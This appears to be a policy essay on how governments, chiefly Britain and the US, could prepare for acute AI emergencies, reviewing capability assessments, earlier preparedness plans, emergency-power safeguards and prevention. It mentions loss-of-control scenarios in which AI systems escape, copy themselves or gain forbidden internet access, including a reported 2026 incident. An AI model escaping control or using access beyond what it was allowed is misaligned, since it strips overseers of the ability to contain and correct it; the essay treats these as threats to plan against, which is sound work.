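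A bigger weakness is that four of the paper's five authors did the ratings themselves. No government has ever had to contain an AI system that resists control, so their judgements about what would work are informed guesses. They call the results illustrative and say they consider the ranking tentative. A full study of 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios would require 1,820 assessments from each rater, with up to five ratings in each. The method also leaves out what each capability would cost and when a government should start paying for it.

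Britain had plenty of people coordinating before 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry complained that officials had concentrated on creating groups, sub-groups and documents instead of skills, technology and infrastructure. A minister could easily misread the pilot's finding about coordination as a reason to set up another committee. The recommendations are to choose the lead institution for each kind of crisis and to check whether it already has working contacts with AI companies, their suppliers and foreign regulators. A minister could do both cheaply, but somebody would still have to build the means of cutting off a dangerous system.

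Officials need the means to act even under rules that governments have already passed, such as the duty in California's SB 53 to report safety incidents. A report does little good if the officials who receive it cannot find the cause of the incident or contain the AI system involved.

### Earlier emergency plans

Two proposals from 2024 applied the comparison with pandemics to practical questions. The first was Akash Wasil's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review. At the time, an executive order by President Biden divided AI work among several agencies. Wasil noted that the order had agencies test AI models for dangerous capabilities but did not settle what the government should do if they found some. It was also unclear which agency, if any, was responsible for loss of control. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

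Wasil's model was the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which the US set up after COVID-19. He thought an AI equivalent should look for threats that no other agency covered, clarify who was responsible for what, work with other countries, run drills and have direct access to the president. Clayton's Force has direct access to the president and may take on the first two tasks. Wasil accepted that AI would be harder to plan for. Scientists understand pathogens much better than they understand AI models, and every pandemic involves a biological agent, whereas AI emergencies could have very different causes.

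The second proposal, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), examined three scenarios: loss of control, the theft of a powerful model by a foreign actor, and users getting round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, it covered how the US government would detect the threat, how it could respond and what was missing.

In the loss-of-control scenario, an AI system speeds up a company's research tenfold, and the safety teams fear that it may soon break out. Some employees want to tell the government but don't know whom to contact. Several recommendations address this problem, including regular government interviews with AI company staff, a hotline staffed by trained experts, and inspectors inside the companies. Others are closer to ordinary emergency planning, such as a dedicated unit, regular drills, and plans with agreed triggers.

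Later events support these ideas. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to accept outside evaluators inside their companies, although these would be independent and not government inspectors. In 2026, one OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access weeks before the security managers understood how serious it was, which supports the emphasis on reporting.

Later plans were more specialised. In 2025 RAND published an outline for responding to loss of control over AI, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published work on preparing for AI security incidents. Mengesha and colleagues say that these plans and the 2024 plan by Wasil and colleagues each examine one kind of threat in depth and ignore the rest. That is a little unfair to Wasil and colleagues, whose plan covered three kinds of threat.

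Comparing many scenarios and planning in detail for one emergency complement each other. The comparison helps a government see which abilities it would need most often, but it doesn't give officials instructions for the start of a crisis. A detailed plan does, though it may not suit a different emergency, as happened when Britain had planned for influenza and faced COVID-19.

### The National Capabilities Assessment

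Britain could include AI scenarios in its existing National Capabilities Assessment, an internal government check of readiness for worst-case scenarios. According to the Cabinet Office, the 2026 assessment covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team challenged the findings.

The assessment measures readiness, which the risk register leaves out. But the Cabinet Office says only that it is addressing the "systemic findings", so outsiders cannot tell which capabilities fell short. The Cabinet Office also plans independent panels to examine preparations for the most severe risks, and ran a pilot in December 2025. These panels could give the public better evidence if their findings are published.

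The assessment probably already helps with some AI emergencies. If phone networks fail, people need many of the same things whether the cause is a storm, a foreign state or an AI agent. The assessment is less likely to show whether anybody could find copies of a runaway system, cut off its computing power or confirm that it was gone. To find that out, officials would have to add a scenario that required those abilities.

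Mengesha and colleagues consider the assessment the only current way for Britain to prepare for an acute AI emergency. That may be slightly too strong, since the government has separately promised to prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous systems. The assessment is still the best place to start, because officials would only need to add AI scenarios to a process they already run.

### Whether governments would abuse emergency powers

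A power to shut down computers could save lives in an AI emergency, but a government could also use it against newspapers or political opponents. This danger is greater with AI than with pandemics, because doctors and laboratories all over a country can see whether people are falling ill, whereas only a few companies and agencies might know whether an AI system is out of control. A government could invent an emergency or mistake something else for one. In November 2026 an American cabinet member suggested that superintelligence might be behind computer failures that had ordinary causes.

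The objection is strongest for the worst scenarios. In the pilot, the only capabilities needed for existential scenarios but not for global catastrophes were ways to contain AI models, the computers they run on, their deployment and the surrounding infrastructure. These powers seem far easier to abuse than a hotline or a drill. Mengesha and colleagues partly allow for this by rating how much each capability would harm other people, and their "do no harm" rule accepts only measures whose sole downside is the money and effort they take. But a government that strictly followed this rule would probably give up some of the powers it would need most.

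Governments could set limits on emergency powers before they need them. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, emergency regulations lapse after 30 days and need Parliament's approval within seven days of ministers presenting them. The government is now reviewing the Act and has asked for views, and it could use the review to decide who may order a shutdown, what evidence they need and how quickly a court or Parliament must examine the order. If ministers write these rules during a crisis, they will have less time to think about limits, and legislators may be too frightened to insist on them.

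None of this would stop a government that ignores its own laws. Drills, hotlines and named leads are therefore a sensible place to start, because they help in many scenarios and give ministers no new power over anyone.

### Whether response would displace prevention

People who think an uncontrolled AI system would be unstoppable may see emergency plans as a distraction. Officials have limited time, and a minister with a plan may feel less need to prevent the emergency. AI companies might also take more risks if they expect the state to deal with the consequences, as banks may lend more recklessly if they expect a bailout.

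British pandemic planning partly supports this objection, because officials mostly prepared for the consequences of influenza and neglected ways to slow its spread. Hallett recommended that risk assessments consider prevention as well as consequences, and the UK government broadly accepted her recommendations.

The pandemic planners gave up on prevention because they thought it was impossible, not because they ran out of time or money. Few people think prevention is impossible for AI. Governments have so far worked more on preventing AI emergencies than on planning for them, so some extra work on response is more likely to fill a gap than to displace prevention.

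Many abilities are useful both before and after something goes wrong. A team that can detect an AI agent on a forbidden network, for example, can raise the alarm early and later help find the agent's copies. Mengesha and colleagues treat detection, verification and monitoring as capabilities a government should use as soon as somebody decides to do something risky.

The balance between prevention and response should still depend on the threat. A government can expect some cyber attacks to succeed and can practise recovering from them. For loss of control, the pilot supports prevention. If stopping an escaped system requires a dozen abilities to work at the same time, and governments have hardly begun to build them, keeping dangerous systems from escaping is much more likely to work.
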